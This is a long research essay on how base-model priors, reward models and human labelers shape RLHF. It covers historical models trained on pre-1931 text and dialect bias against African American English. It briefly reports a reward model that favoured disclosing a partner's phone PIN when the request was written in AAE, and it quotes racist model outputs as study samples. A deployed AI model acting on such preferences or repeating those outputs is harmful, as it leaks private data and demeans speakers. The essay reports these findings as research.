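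The one exception was that PPO gave all four combinations of model and dataset about the same balance between seeming informative and seeming kind, while DPO did not. This may be because all the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3, so the Qwen model may have learned some of Llama's values along with the labelers'.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, started from genuine base models, so their experiment isolates pretraining better. They trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on its own example answers and on the other's, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The models grouped more by base model than by example answers, with scores of 0.104 and 0.028 respectively on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly separate ones.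 Both scores are low, so neither factor explains most of the variation. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which could account for part of the difference.

Before fine-tuning, T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero on the test of believable conclusions. After each was fine-tuned on its usual data, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, and most versions kept the same direction when the researchers swapped the data. The base model seems to have influenced the direction of the bias, but a developer who inspected only the base model's answers would have missed this.

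The starting model doesn't always matter most. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested reward models on questions they could answer correctly, then added a user who suggested a wrong answer:

| Reward model | Starting model | Sided with the mistaken user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3 8B | 23.7% |
| Skywork V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% |
| AllenAI | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% |

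Changing the starting model within the Skywork pipeline made a difference of 7 points, while changing the pipeline and keeping Llama 3.1 8B made a difference of more than 27. The starting model had a clearer effect on confidence. When the two Skywork models chose between answers marked as low, medium or high confidence, the Llama version's choices correlated with correctness at 0.35 and the Qwen version's at 0.18.

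Political stances also seem easier to overwrite, since in Bhatia and colleagues' tests, training on WildChat made both Llama and Qwen more neutral. A likely reason is that many WildChat conversations addressed political topics directly, while few preference pairs involve a choice between love and freedom. The trained model's answers would then depend on the labels for the questions they cover and on the starting model for everything else.

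Not every odd value in a reward model comes from its starting model. In the 2025 word rankings, the small Gemma reward model scored "blacks" about as low as "killers". The researchers suggest that training for harmlessness may have caused this. Preference data often penalizes hostile messages about a group, and a reward model could learn to penalize any mention of the group.

### Why the families differ

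Nobody outside Meta and Google can say why Llama leans toward freedom and Gemma toward love, because neither company has released its pretraining text. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives the usual public description of Gemma 2's data, which would fit almost any recent model: mainly English web documents, code and scientific articles, filtered to remove unsafe material and personal information.

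The preference for "Love" could come from the mixture of sources or from the filtering, since removing hostile text might leave a larger share of affectionate text. Training methods also differ. Google trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 partly to imitate the predictions of the 27B version, a technique called distillation, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar method for the next generation. Distillation could explain why the smaller Gemma models share the preference, but probably not where it came from, because the 27B model also preferred "Love".

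Finding the cause would require two base models that differ in only one of these respects. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different text and rejected it as too expensive.

### Which base model to defer to

Llama, Gemma and Qwen have different priors, at least on this question. If a base model's prior were simply the consensus of the internet, theirs should be roughly the same. A developer who wants to use web text to counteract labelers' bias therefore has to choose a base model, and that choice brings in values that neither the people who wrote the web text nor the labelers agreed on.

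"What is the greatest thing ever?" has no correct answer, and many people would accept either love or freedom, so two base models could disagree about it and still agree on the capital of Australia, or that massacres are bad. One-word answers also leave out most of what matters in a real answer. The 2025 paper found similar patterns in specially constructed answers of several tokens, but a model that ranks "love" first won't necessarily give kinder advice about a divorce.

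Still, labelers' opinions matter most on questions without a correct answer, where base models seem least likely to agree. Developers may not notice the difference, either. All ten public reward models did well on a standard leaderboard, but *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found that performance on such benchmarks was only inconsistently related to social behavior.

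### The base model inside the reward model

If the reward model has inherited values from its own starting model, the base model's prior enters RLHF through the reward as well as through the KL penalty.

Suppose a language model answers "freedom" 70% of the time and "love" 30%, and labelers are evenly split. A reward model that learned only from the labels would score the two equally, and RLHF would leave the 70% alone. Now suppose the reward model started from the same language model and kept a tenth of its lean, measured in log odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, the new odds are

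$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{0.1/0.1} \approx 5.4$$

so "freedom" rises to 84%, although no labeler preferred it. Halving $\beta$ raises it to 93%. Weakening the KL penalty therefore strengthens anything the reward model inherited, not just the labelers' preferences. If the reward model had instead come from a family with the opposite lean, the result at $\beta = 0.1$ would be 50%, which looks like a faithful copy of the labelers but is really two priors canceling out.

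Christian and colleagues argue that changing the KL penalty, as Xiao and colleagues proposed, addresses only half the problem of preference collapse, because a model that matches its reward model perfectly will also match the values the reward model inherited.

The controlled runs trained reward models but didn't use them to train an assistant, so they don't show how much of the inherited lean would reach one. Fein and colleagues didn't test this for the biases they studied either. A developer could still find where the labels allow such a lean by training reward models from several families on the same data and looking for answers they score differently. Where the models disagree, the preference data didn't determine the score. Agreement is harder to interpret, since the families could share a bias from similar web text.

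## Models trained only on text from before 1931

Comparing Llama, Gemma and Qwen is unlikely to reveal a mistake that most present-day writers share, because all three presumably learned mostly from recent text. A model trained on text from another period offers a better comparison. The largest such model so far took the opposite side from a modern chatbot on 10 of 12 moral questions, although the period of the text may not explain all of the difference.

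### Building a model from old text

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The text stops at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

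The team also trained a second model on modern web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The two models differ almost only in the period of their training text. They also differ in text quality, because software transcribed the old pages from scans and garbled many words. In the team's experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

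Talkie did about as well as its twin on language understanding and numeracy, but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and an earlier cutoff. Its 54 billion tokens date from 1700 to 1913, and nearly 98% of them come from books in Harvard Library's collections. Other groups have built smaller models of this kind, including Ranke-4B, a family with several cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

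### How later material leaks in

Text from after 1930 can get into the training data if a library catalog gives the wrong date for a book, or if a modern editor has added an introduction or footnotes to an old one. Talkie's developers filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

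The TypewriterLM team traced two of its leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials. The catalog sometimes dated every volume in a series by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could be listed as nineteenth-century.

The team measured leakage by asking several models about 1,744 historical events. Talkie's chat version gave correct information about 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For one chat version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. These rates probably understate the leakage, because a model that recalls only a fifth of the events before its cutoff may also have absorbed later material that it can't recall.

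Post-training can also introduce modern influence. Talkie's developers first trained it on example answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then used DPO, with a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the answers. This raised Talkie's average instruction-following score from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

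Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback made Talkie's behavior less true to its period. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters came out of reinforcement learning "speaking in listicles". This is a small real-life test of whether a base model can limit its labelers' influence. The old text can't have contained many listicles, but the model still learned to write them.

TypewriterLM's developers were stricter and let each example answer use only words from a single pre-1913 passage, plus common function words such as "the" and "this". But Claude Opus wrote the first thousand instructions, and a language model chose which examples to keep. The rule keeps out modern vocabulary more reliably than modern values, since the model choosing examples can still favor old passages that suit present-day taste.

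### What the models believe

Talkie generated an answer describing a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder's article on the model. But its answers are inconsistent, and Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* mentions a user who got it to predict a world war in 1936.

Talkie's "1930 consensus" is a blend of about a century of print, mostly by people who could get published. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports asking 100 copies of Talkie what year it was. The median answer was about 1860, and one copy named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the current US president. When Breen asked 70 copies about themselves, the answers overwhelmingly described men, often in London, with jobs such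 as physician or journalist.

The main test of Talkie's moral attitudes is in *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, on topics such as contraception, premarital sex and whether a married woman should take a job if her husband can support the household. They had Talkie and GPT-5.5 complete each sentence at least 25 times, and generally used each model's most common position. The models' positions were opposite on 10 of the 12 questions. Talkie's answer on interracial marriage was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

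The figure of 10 out of 12 probably overstates how much moral views in general have changed, because the researchers picked contested topics and took four of the questions from a list of those where opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 initial attempts, so the researchers made it choose one.

GPT-5.5 and Talkie differ in post-training as well as training text, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the text's period from the effect of modern labelers. Yakura and colleagues suggest replacing GPT-5.5 with Talkie's web-trained twin, which would be a much better comparison. Their paper describes the Talkie model they used as instruction-tuned in one place and not instruction-tuned in another, so it's unclear how much Claude's judgments had already affected it.

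Five of the eight Talkie positions checked against the earliest available Gallup polls matched the majority. That is weak support, since coin flips would match at least five 36% of the time. The polls are also from 1936 or later, so a mismatch could mean that public opinion had changed since Talkie's text was written.

There is less evidence from other historical models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. When researchers prompted them with a period phrase meaning "the Jewish question in Galicia", one repeated the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and a larger one invented population statistics. Because the prompt raised the topic, these samples don't show how often such prejudice appears unprompted. Given a neutral news opening, the larger model wrote a birth notice. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a classical Chinese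 model also reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

TypewriterLM's developers didn't test its moral or social attitudes. They warn that values from after 1913 may have leaked into the model unnoticed, because finding them would require prompting it for specific responses and judging those responses.

### How modern models represent the past

*Chronologic*, a benchmark from September 2026, suggests that a modern base model's consensus does not cover every period, even though its training data includes plenty of old text. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) based the benchmark's 866 questions on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897.

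In one version of the test, the researchers compared the probability a model gave to the right answer with the probabilities it gave to wrong or anachronistic ones. The table shows how often the right answer got the highest probability. A random guess would be right roughly 13% to 25% of the time, depending on the number of wrong answers.

| Model | Filling gaps in period text | Passages for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
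|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (base) | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

Without fine-tuning on period text, both Qwen models did worse than chance in the first two columns. Underwood and colleagues explain that the answers there are long enough that style determines which is most probable, and modern models assign higher probability to modern prose than to authentic period prose. The result is therefore better evidence about style than about moral views. It also shows that old text in the training data has little influence on a modern model's default probabilities, even when the question specifies the period.

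The best modern models did much better when they wrote their own answers. On questions that required writing for a particular context, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and Talkie's chat version scored 32.9, on a scale where real period answers average 90. But the strongest models tended to caricature the period, using too many "thees" and "thous" and portraying women as exaggeratedly pious.

### Correcting today's labelers with a 1930 model

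Suppose a developer had only Talkie's base model and hired labelers with present-day views. The labelers would look biased, since their views would lean the same way and most of the training text would contradict them. A developer who trusted the text would try to move the model back toward the views of 1930.

The table gives the likely direction of the pull. Only the first row has a direct test behind it.

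| What labelers prefer | What the old text favors | Would the correction be an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting marriage between races | Opposing it | Yes |
| Accepting a married woman's choice to work | Probably opposing it | Yes |
| Saying that smoking causes lung cancer | Doubting it or not mentioning it | Yes |
| Treating bacterial pneumonia with antibiotics | Older treatments | Yes |
| Giving a simple answer as a list | Ordinary prose | No |

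The medical corrections are errors regardless of anyone's values. Alexander Fleming reported his discovery of penicillin in 1929, but doctors didn't use it widely until the 1940s, and the studies that convinced most doctors that smoking was harmful began to appear in 1950. Yakura and colleagues excluded questions of fact, including Gallup's question about smoking and lung cancer, so the medical rows are inferred from history rather than measured on Talkie.

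Classifying the corrections on race and women's work as errors involves a moral judgment that many writers in 1930 would have disputed. But the old view also included factual claims. Talkie's answers contained both disapproval of interracial marriage and a prediction that such marriages would fail because of race.

The KL formula shows how much damage the correction could do. Suppose the 1930 model accepts interracial marriage 5% of the time and 95% of labelers prefer answers that accept it. With $\beta = 1$, the two sources cancel out:

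$$\frac{5}{95}\times\frac{95}{5} = 1$$

The trained model would accept interracial marriage only half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would accept it almost always, because the labelers' preferences override the base model's when the penalty is weaker. They would also override the base model's preferences on the list.

These examples are all subjects on which knowledge or opinion has changed. The 1930 model's answers would match those of today's labelers on arithmetic, grammar and most of geography, but deferring to a base model makes little difference where the two sources agree. When decades separate them, many of their disagreements will be about things that people have since learned or reconsidered.

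### Whether the record of past arguments helps

A modern base model is much less likely than Talkie to make the errors in the table, because its training text also covers the civil rights movement and the smoking studies. That text records the arguments that changed people's minds and which side won.

That helps with settled disputes, but having the right arguments in the training text isn't enough. Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792, and John Stuart Mill published *The Subjection of Women* in 1869. Talkie's training text very probably includes both. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, so a good argument has little effect on its default answers while most writers still reject the conclusion.

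Old text may still contain principles that could correct its prejudices. In the Yakura experiment, some participants pointed out to Talkie that its answers supported equality in the abstract but not when they concerned particular groups. *ProgressGym* (2024) found something similar when it compared models representing each century from the 13th to the 21st. Some values shifted sharply, while scores on moral foundations, a set of broad moral concerns, stayed similar. Perhaps people changed their principles less than their views of who those principles applied to, though the test may have missed finer differences.

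This supports asking a base model to check its views against its own principles more than deferring to its first answer. Even careful reasoning wouldn't have been enough for the medical cases, which needed evidence that nobody had yet collected.

The training text can't show which minority view in an open dispute will eventually be accepted. Many never are, so labelers' disagreement with the base model is no evidence that their view will be.

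### Mixed decades and cutoff dates

Current models also blend text from different years, although probably over a shorter span than Talkie's. Suppose a model's pages on some illness are spread evenly over the ten years before its cutoff, and doctors reversed their advice one year before the cutoff. About 90% of the pages would give the old advice, and a model that predicted them perfectly would usually give it too. Labelers who knew the new advice would be right but would again look like a biased minority.

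Even simple facts can go out of date. A model trained on text up to 1913 could reasonably name Melbourne as Australia's capital, because the government didn't move to Canberra until 1927.

Specifying a date in the prompt can help. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong historical contexts, its scores fell by 6 to 14 points, so it does use that information. But a date can't give a model knowledge from after its training cutoff, which has to come from labelers, later training or a search tool.

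The decade of the training text may also affect the social attitudes a model expresses. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned modern models on popular novels from each decade. When the models completed a sentence about a chief executive, they described a woman in 4 of 50 responses (8%) for the 1950s and 11 of 50 (22%) for the 2010s.

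Later text wasn't consistently less prejudiced. When the prompt was about someone defacing a monument, the share of responses naming a Muslim rose from 26% for the 1990s to 38% for the 2000s. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the attacks of September 11, 2001 explain the rise, but the figure was already 36% for the 1980s, so the increase may be due to chance.

A developer could let labelers overrule the base model more easily on subjects where knowledge is changing quickly. The ordinary KL penalty can't do this by itself, because it applies the same weight to every subject.

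## Prejudice against a dialect that labelers and web text share

Talkie's answers about race differ from those of today's labelers, so comparing them exposes the older view. Comparison doesn't expose a prejudice that labelers and web text share. One such prejudice is against African American English (AAE), a variety with its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers. Labelers have marked inoffensive posts in AAE as offensive, and models trained on web text associate the dialect with traits such as laziness.

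### Labelers and offensive tweets

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labeled. They used an existing model to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE). Labelers were more likely to call a tweet "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35) when this estimate was higher.

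They then trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it gave tweets a label that the labelers had not given them:

| Label | AAE tweets wrongly flagged | White-aligned tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (first collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (second collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These are mistakes even by the labelers' own standards, but they don't prove that the labelers were biased. The first collection's makers had searched for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech database, so its AAE tweets may have been unusually hostile. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier can learn a false link between AAE and abuse even from perfect labels.

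An experiment gave better evidence. Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets and collected five new judgments of each tweet under each of three conditions, with different labelers in each. Some labelers saw only the tweet, some also learned its likely dialect, and some got a prompt to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets:

| What labelers knew | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
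|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same, so the added context must have changed the judgments. For the second question, only the effect of mentioning race was statistically significant. The lower figures aren't necessarily correct, because three-quarters of the labelers were white and some may have answered "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced.

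This is labeler bias, not label noise. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five separate sets of labeled tweets, and all five classifiers tended to flag AAE more often. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared toxicity ratings with labelers' answers to questions about race. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), labelers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated AAE as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic.

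### What models associate with the dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 language models. Ten of them had no training on human feedback, so their results bear on whether a base model could have corrected those labelers. The researchers adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers.

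Their main materials were 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into standard American English (SAE). One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and read off the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". An adjective's association with AAE is the average of

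$$\ln\frac{P(\text{adjective} \mid \text{AAE version})}{P(\text{adjective} \mid \text{SAE version})}$$

If a model assigned "lazy" a probability of 3% after the AAE version and 2% after the SAE version (invented figures), the pair would contribute $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. The prompt never mentions race. The tests gave broadly similar results on unmatched tweets in the two dialects.

The adjectives that the models linked most strongly to AAE were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in surveys going back to 1933. The models also linked AAE speakers to less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they favored conviction 68.7% of the time for AAE and 62.1% for SAE. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree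 murder, they favored the death penalty 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for SAE. Any consistent gap is a problem when the dialect is irrelevant to the verdict, even though no court would decide a case this way.

The researchers also asked the models directly about African Americans. To see what human feedback changed, they compared GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives the average favorability of each model's top five adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

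| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Contains a text in AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

When the prompt named the group, GPT-3's adjectives included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's included "brilliant" and "passionate". When the prompt contained only the dialect, both models' lists included "lazy" and "dirty".

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides the prejudice without removing it. Their comparison covers only nine prompts and one pair of models, which may differ in more than human feedback. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the change in the second row could plausibly be between −0.34 and +0.58. That range allows for a modest improvement, but not one as large as the 1.27-point gain in the first row.

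The labels may explain the difference. Labelers can easily recognize and reject an insult aimed at a named group. But Hofmann and colleagues note that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and SAE speakers equally, so the associations from pretraining stay in place.

Larger base models processed African American English better and expressed less prejudice openly, but their hidden prejudice against the dialect was stronger.

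### Retests on newer models

Four later papers cover newer models or reward models, and all report some bias against AAE. The size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 standard comparisons, both in the original English and in a rule-based translation into African American English (AAE). Every model picked the better answer less often in AAE, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. In one comparison, the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model preferred the refusal when the question was in the original wording, but preferred an answer giving the PIN as "1234" when the question was in AAE.

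The reward models also gave the AAE translations lower scores than the originals, with mostly medium to large effects. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. Those pairs lacked the usual user prompt, which could have affected the scores. Reward models may also give lower scores to altered text, since the AAE version was the translation in the first test and the original in the second. The evidence that reward models judge answers less accurately in AAE is therefore stronger than the evidence that they penalize the dialect itself.

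Nearly all of these reward models came from post-trained or preference-trained systems, so the test can't show whether pretraining or the labels caused the problem. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the preference data, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model to rate Hofmann's matched tweets on 12 traits. The models generally gave the SAE versions higher scores for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gaps were mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet separately, and larger when they saw both versions together, growing by about half for DeepSeek-V3. Labelers, and the AI models that replace them, usually compare answers side by side, so preference data may be collected in the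 format where the bias is larger.

Naming the dialect had helped Sap's labelers, but it didn't reliably help the models. It widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model in side-by-side comparisons, but narrowed them for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when the models rated tweets separately.

Abdullah and Orji (2026) ran the broadest retest, in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They gave matched AAE and SAE texts to ten open-weight models, including some base models, and measured the probabilities of adjectives describing tenants, neighbors and roommates. AAE raised the probability of negative adjectives relative to SAE in nine of the ten models for neighbors and in all ten for roommates.

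These effects were small. Depending on the test, the dialects shifted probabilities 1.03 to 1.51 times as much as trivial changes did, such as saying someone likes red instead of blue. AAE also raised the probability of both "dirty" and "clean" for roommates, so some of the shift doesn't reflect a coherent stereotype. The agreement among models is better evidence of bias than the size of the effect. Abdullah and Orji didn't compare base models with post-trained ones, so their results don't update the GPT-3 comparison.

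*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six post-trained models judged a tweet's sentiment the same way in AAE and SAE. To limit the effect of translation errors, the researchers translated each tweet into SAE and back, and kept only tweets that received the same label in both AAE versions. Gemma 3 still labeled the SAE version differently for 13% of these tweets, and Llama 3.1 70B did so for 48%. Llama also changed its label fairly often between two AAE versions of the same tweet, so some of its 48% may be general instability. The changed labels show that dialect affected the result, but not whether the models judged AAE speakers more harshly.

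The bias therefore persists in models newer than those Hofmann and colleagues tested, but the studies used different measures, so their results can't show whether it has shrunk. These papers mainly cover open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures may not apply to the leading commercial models of late 2026.

### Agreement from a shared cause

Web authors and labelers live in the same society, so both can pick up its prejudices. The web also contains parodies of African American English (AAE), which Hofmann and colleagues cite as an example of how stereotypes enter pretraining data.

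There is little authentic AAE to offset them. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to look for AAE in 12 pretraining collections. AAE documents made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of each collection, apart from a strictly educational one. These figures may be too high. When native speakers read samples from C4, a popular collection of web pages, they found features of AAE in fewer than half. They judged that 51% of the samples with those features were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing.

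Filtering makes the problem worse. C4's developers removed pages containing blocklisted words. *Data Caricatures* reports that this removed about 37% of the documents classified as AAE, compared with 8% of all documents. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters, and 13 were more likely to keep SAE than AAE. The 13 included toxicity filters, which developers often train on human labels, so here too, earlier labelers helped choose the text that the base model learned from.

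Suppose a base model and a group of labelers are each right on 80% of yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so an answer they agree on is right $64/68 = 94\%$ of the time.

Now suppose a shared prejudice makes both of them wrong on 15% of questions, and their other errors are independent. To keep each source's accuracy at 80%, each must be right on about 94% of the remaining questions. They are then both right on 75.3% of all questions and both wrong on 15.3%:

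$$\frac{75.3}{75.3+15.3} \approx 83\%$$

Agreement now raises confidence from 80% to only 83%. On the questions the prejudice affects, the two sources always agree and are always wrong.

A cause shared by a base model and its labelers can be harmless. Both may answer "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital of Australia and both learned that fact. But their agreement is weak evidence for an answer if they would still agree on it even if it were false. Stereotypes about AAE speakers would spread through web text and labelers' judgments whether or not they were true, so agreement is very weak evidence for them. Pulling a model back toward its base model can't cancel an error that the base model and labelers share, just as it can't when both lean the same way politically.

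### What corrected the error

Better instructions helped the human labelers in Sap's experiment. Such instructions had inconsistent effects on models, so a developer who replaces labelers with an AI judge can't assume the same instructions will work.

Labelers who speak AAE can catch mistakes that an automated classifier and outsiders would miss. Among the C4 documents that the classifier was at least 90% sure were AAE, native speakers in Deas's study found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

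The same native speakers agreed no more often than chance about which texts reinforced stereotypes, so speaking the dialect doesn't settle every question. It's also unclear whether a chatbot should answer AAE in AAE. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested preferred replies in SAE, but their paper cites a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used SAE.

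Matched pairs, which are texts with the same meaning in different dialects, can be used to test both labelers and the base model for this prejudice. A judgment about offensiveness or guilt shouldn't depend on the dialect. That standard comes from neither the labelers nor web text, and applying it doesn't require knowing what most people think. A developer could randomly give labelers one version or the other and compare their ratings, then run the same test on the base model.

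Retraining a model on pairs of tweets that differ in dialect has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give each tweet in African American English the scores it had given the Standard American English version. This reduced the gap between the dialects' scores for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately. In side-by-side comparisons, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

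Changing a model's internal activations worked more consistently. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* calculated the average difference between a model's activations for AAE and SAE texts, then added a multiple of it as the model ran. The share of tweets that received the same sentiment label in both dialects rose by 4 to 14 percentage points in all six models, but never exceeded 86%. Three native speakers on the research team also compared continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which came from the adjusted model. They judged the adjusted version a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time, and the original 9.8%.

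Matched pairs test whether a classifier judges both versions the same way, not whether its judgment is right, so a classifier that flagged every tweet would pass. The test is also invalid if the translation changes the meaning, for instance by removing a swear word or making a joke sound serious, so someone who knows the dialect well has to check the pairs.

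## Whether web text is common sense and has authority over labelers

People who want the base model to restrain its labelers often call what it has learned common sense. They assume that most people share a large body of beliefs, and that a base model's probabilities deserve some authority when labelers disagree with them. Surveys show that people agree most about plain physical facts and less about opinions and society, where labelers' biases matter most. Web text is useful evidence of what people think about those subjects, but it has no special authority over labelers.

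### Measuring common sense

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts published the main measurement of common sense in *PNAS* in 2024. They collected 4,407 short claims that somebody had treated as obvious, or hoped others would. The claims came from news articles, campaign emails, aphorisms, two databases of everyday knowledge that AI researchers use, and people asked for examples. They recruited 2,046 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw 50 random claims and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. The average claim got about 23 ratings.

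The score for a claim has two parts. Consensus measures how far people are from an even split. If a share $p$ of them agree with the claim,

$$\text{consensus} = 2\,\bigl|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr|$$

This is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict which side the majority takes. The full score, which Whiting and Watts call commonsensicality, is

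$$\sqrt{\text{consensus} \times \text{awareness}}$$

A claim therefore scores highly only if people agree about it and know that they agree. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, give the example "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of the 22 people who rated it, 19 agreed and 21 expected most others to agree. This gives a consensus of 73%, an awareness of 95%, and a score of 83%.

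The median claim scored 70%. A claim would get about that score if 77% of people agreed with it and 90% knew which side was the majority. So a clear majority agrees with the typical claim, but a sizable minority disagrees.

### Where people agreed

Statements of fact scored 9.38 points higher than opinions on average. Liu (2024), in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides on the paper, reports that technology, natural science and geography scored high, while philosophy, social science and religion scored low. *Common sense is not actually very common*, a press article about the research, reports that people readily accepted "triangles have three sides" as common sense, for example, but were less likely to accept "all human beings are created equal".

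The article reports that only about 44% of the claims seemed commonsensical to at least 75% of raters, and only 6.6% to all of them. The second figure probably understates how many beliefs are nearly universal. If 95% of the public accepts a claim, 23 random raters will all accept it only 31% of the time, and a single careless click can prevent unanimity.

Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who gave matching answers on many claims. Nobody had rated every claim, so they trained a model to predict the missing answers. Liu reports that in a sample of 50 claims, only about 8% of people shared the same answers on a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody did on half of them. These figures are probably too high because the model tended to overestimate agreement.

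This test is very demanding. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, a summary from Watts's research group, explains that to match, two people had to hold the same belief and expect the same of others. One different answer puts a person outside the group. If 80% of people took the majority side on each of 50 claims, and their answers to different claims were unrelated, only about one person in 70,000 would side with the majority on all 50. A base model that gave the most popular answer to every question could therefore express a set of opinions that hardly anyone holds.

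According to Penn Today, age, education and political leaning had little effect on a person's score, although people who were better at understanding others' thoughts scored higher. This is weak evidence that it makes little difference which labelers a company hires, because nearly all the participants lived in the United States, 62% had at least a four-year degree, and about half were Democrats while only 26% were Republicans. A person's score also averages 50 mixed claims, so a few sharp political disagreements would barely affect it.

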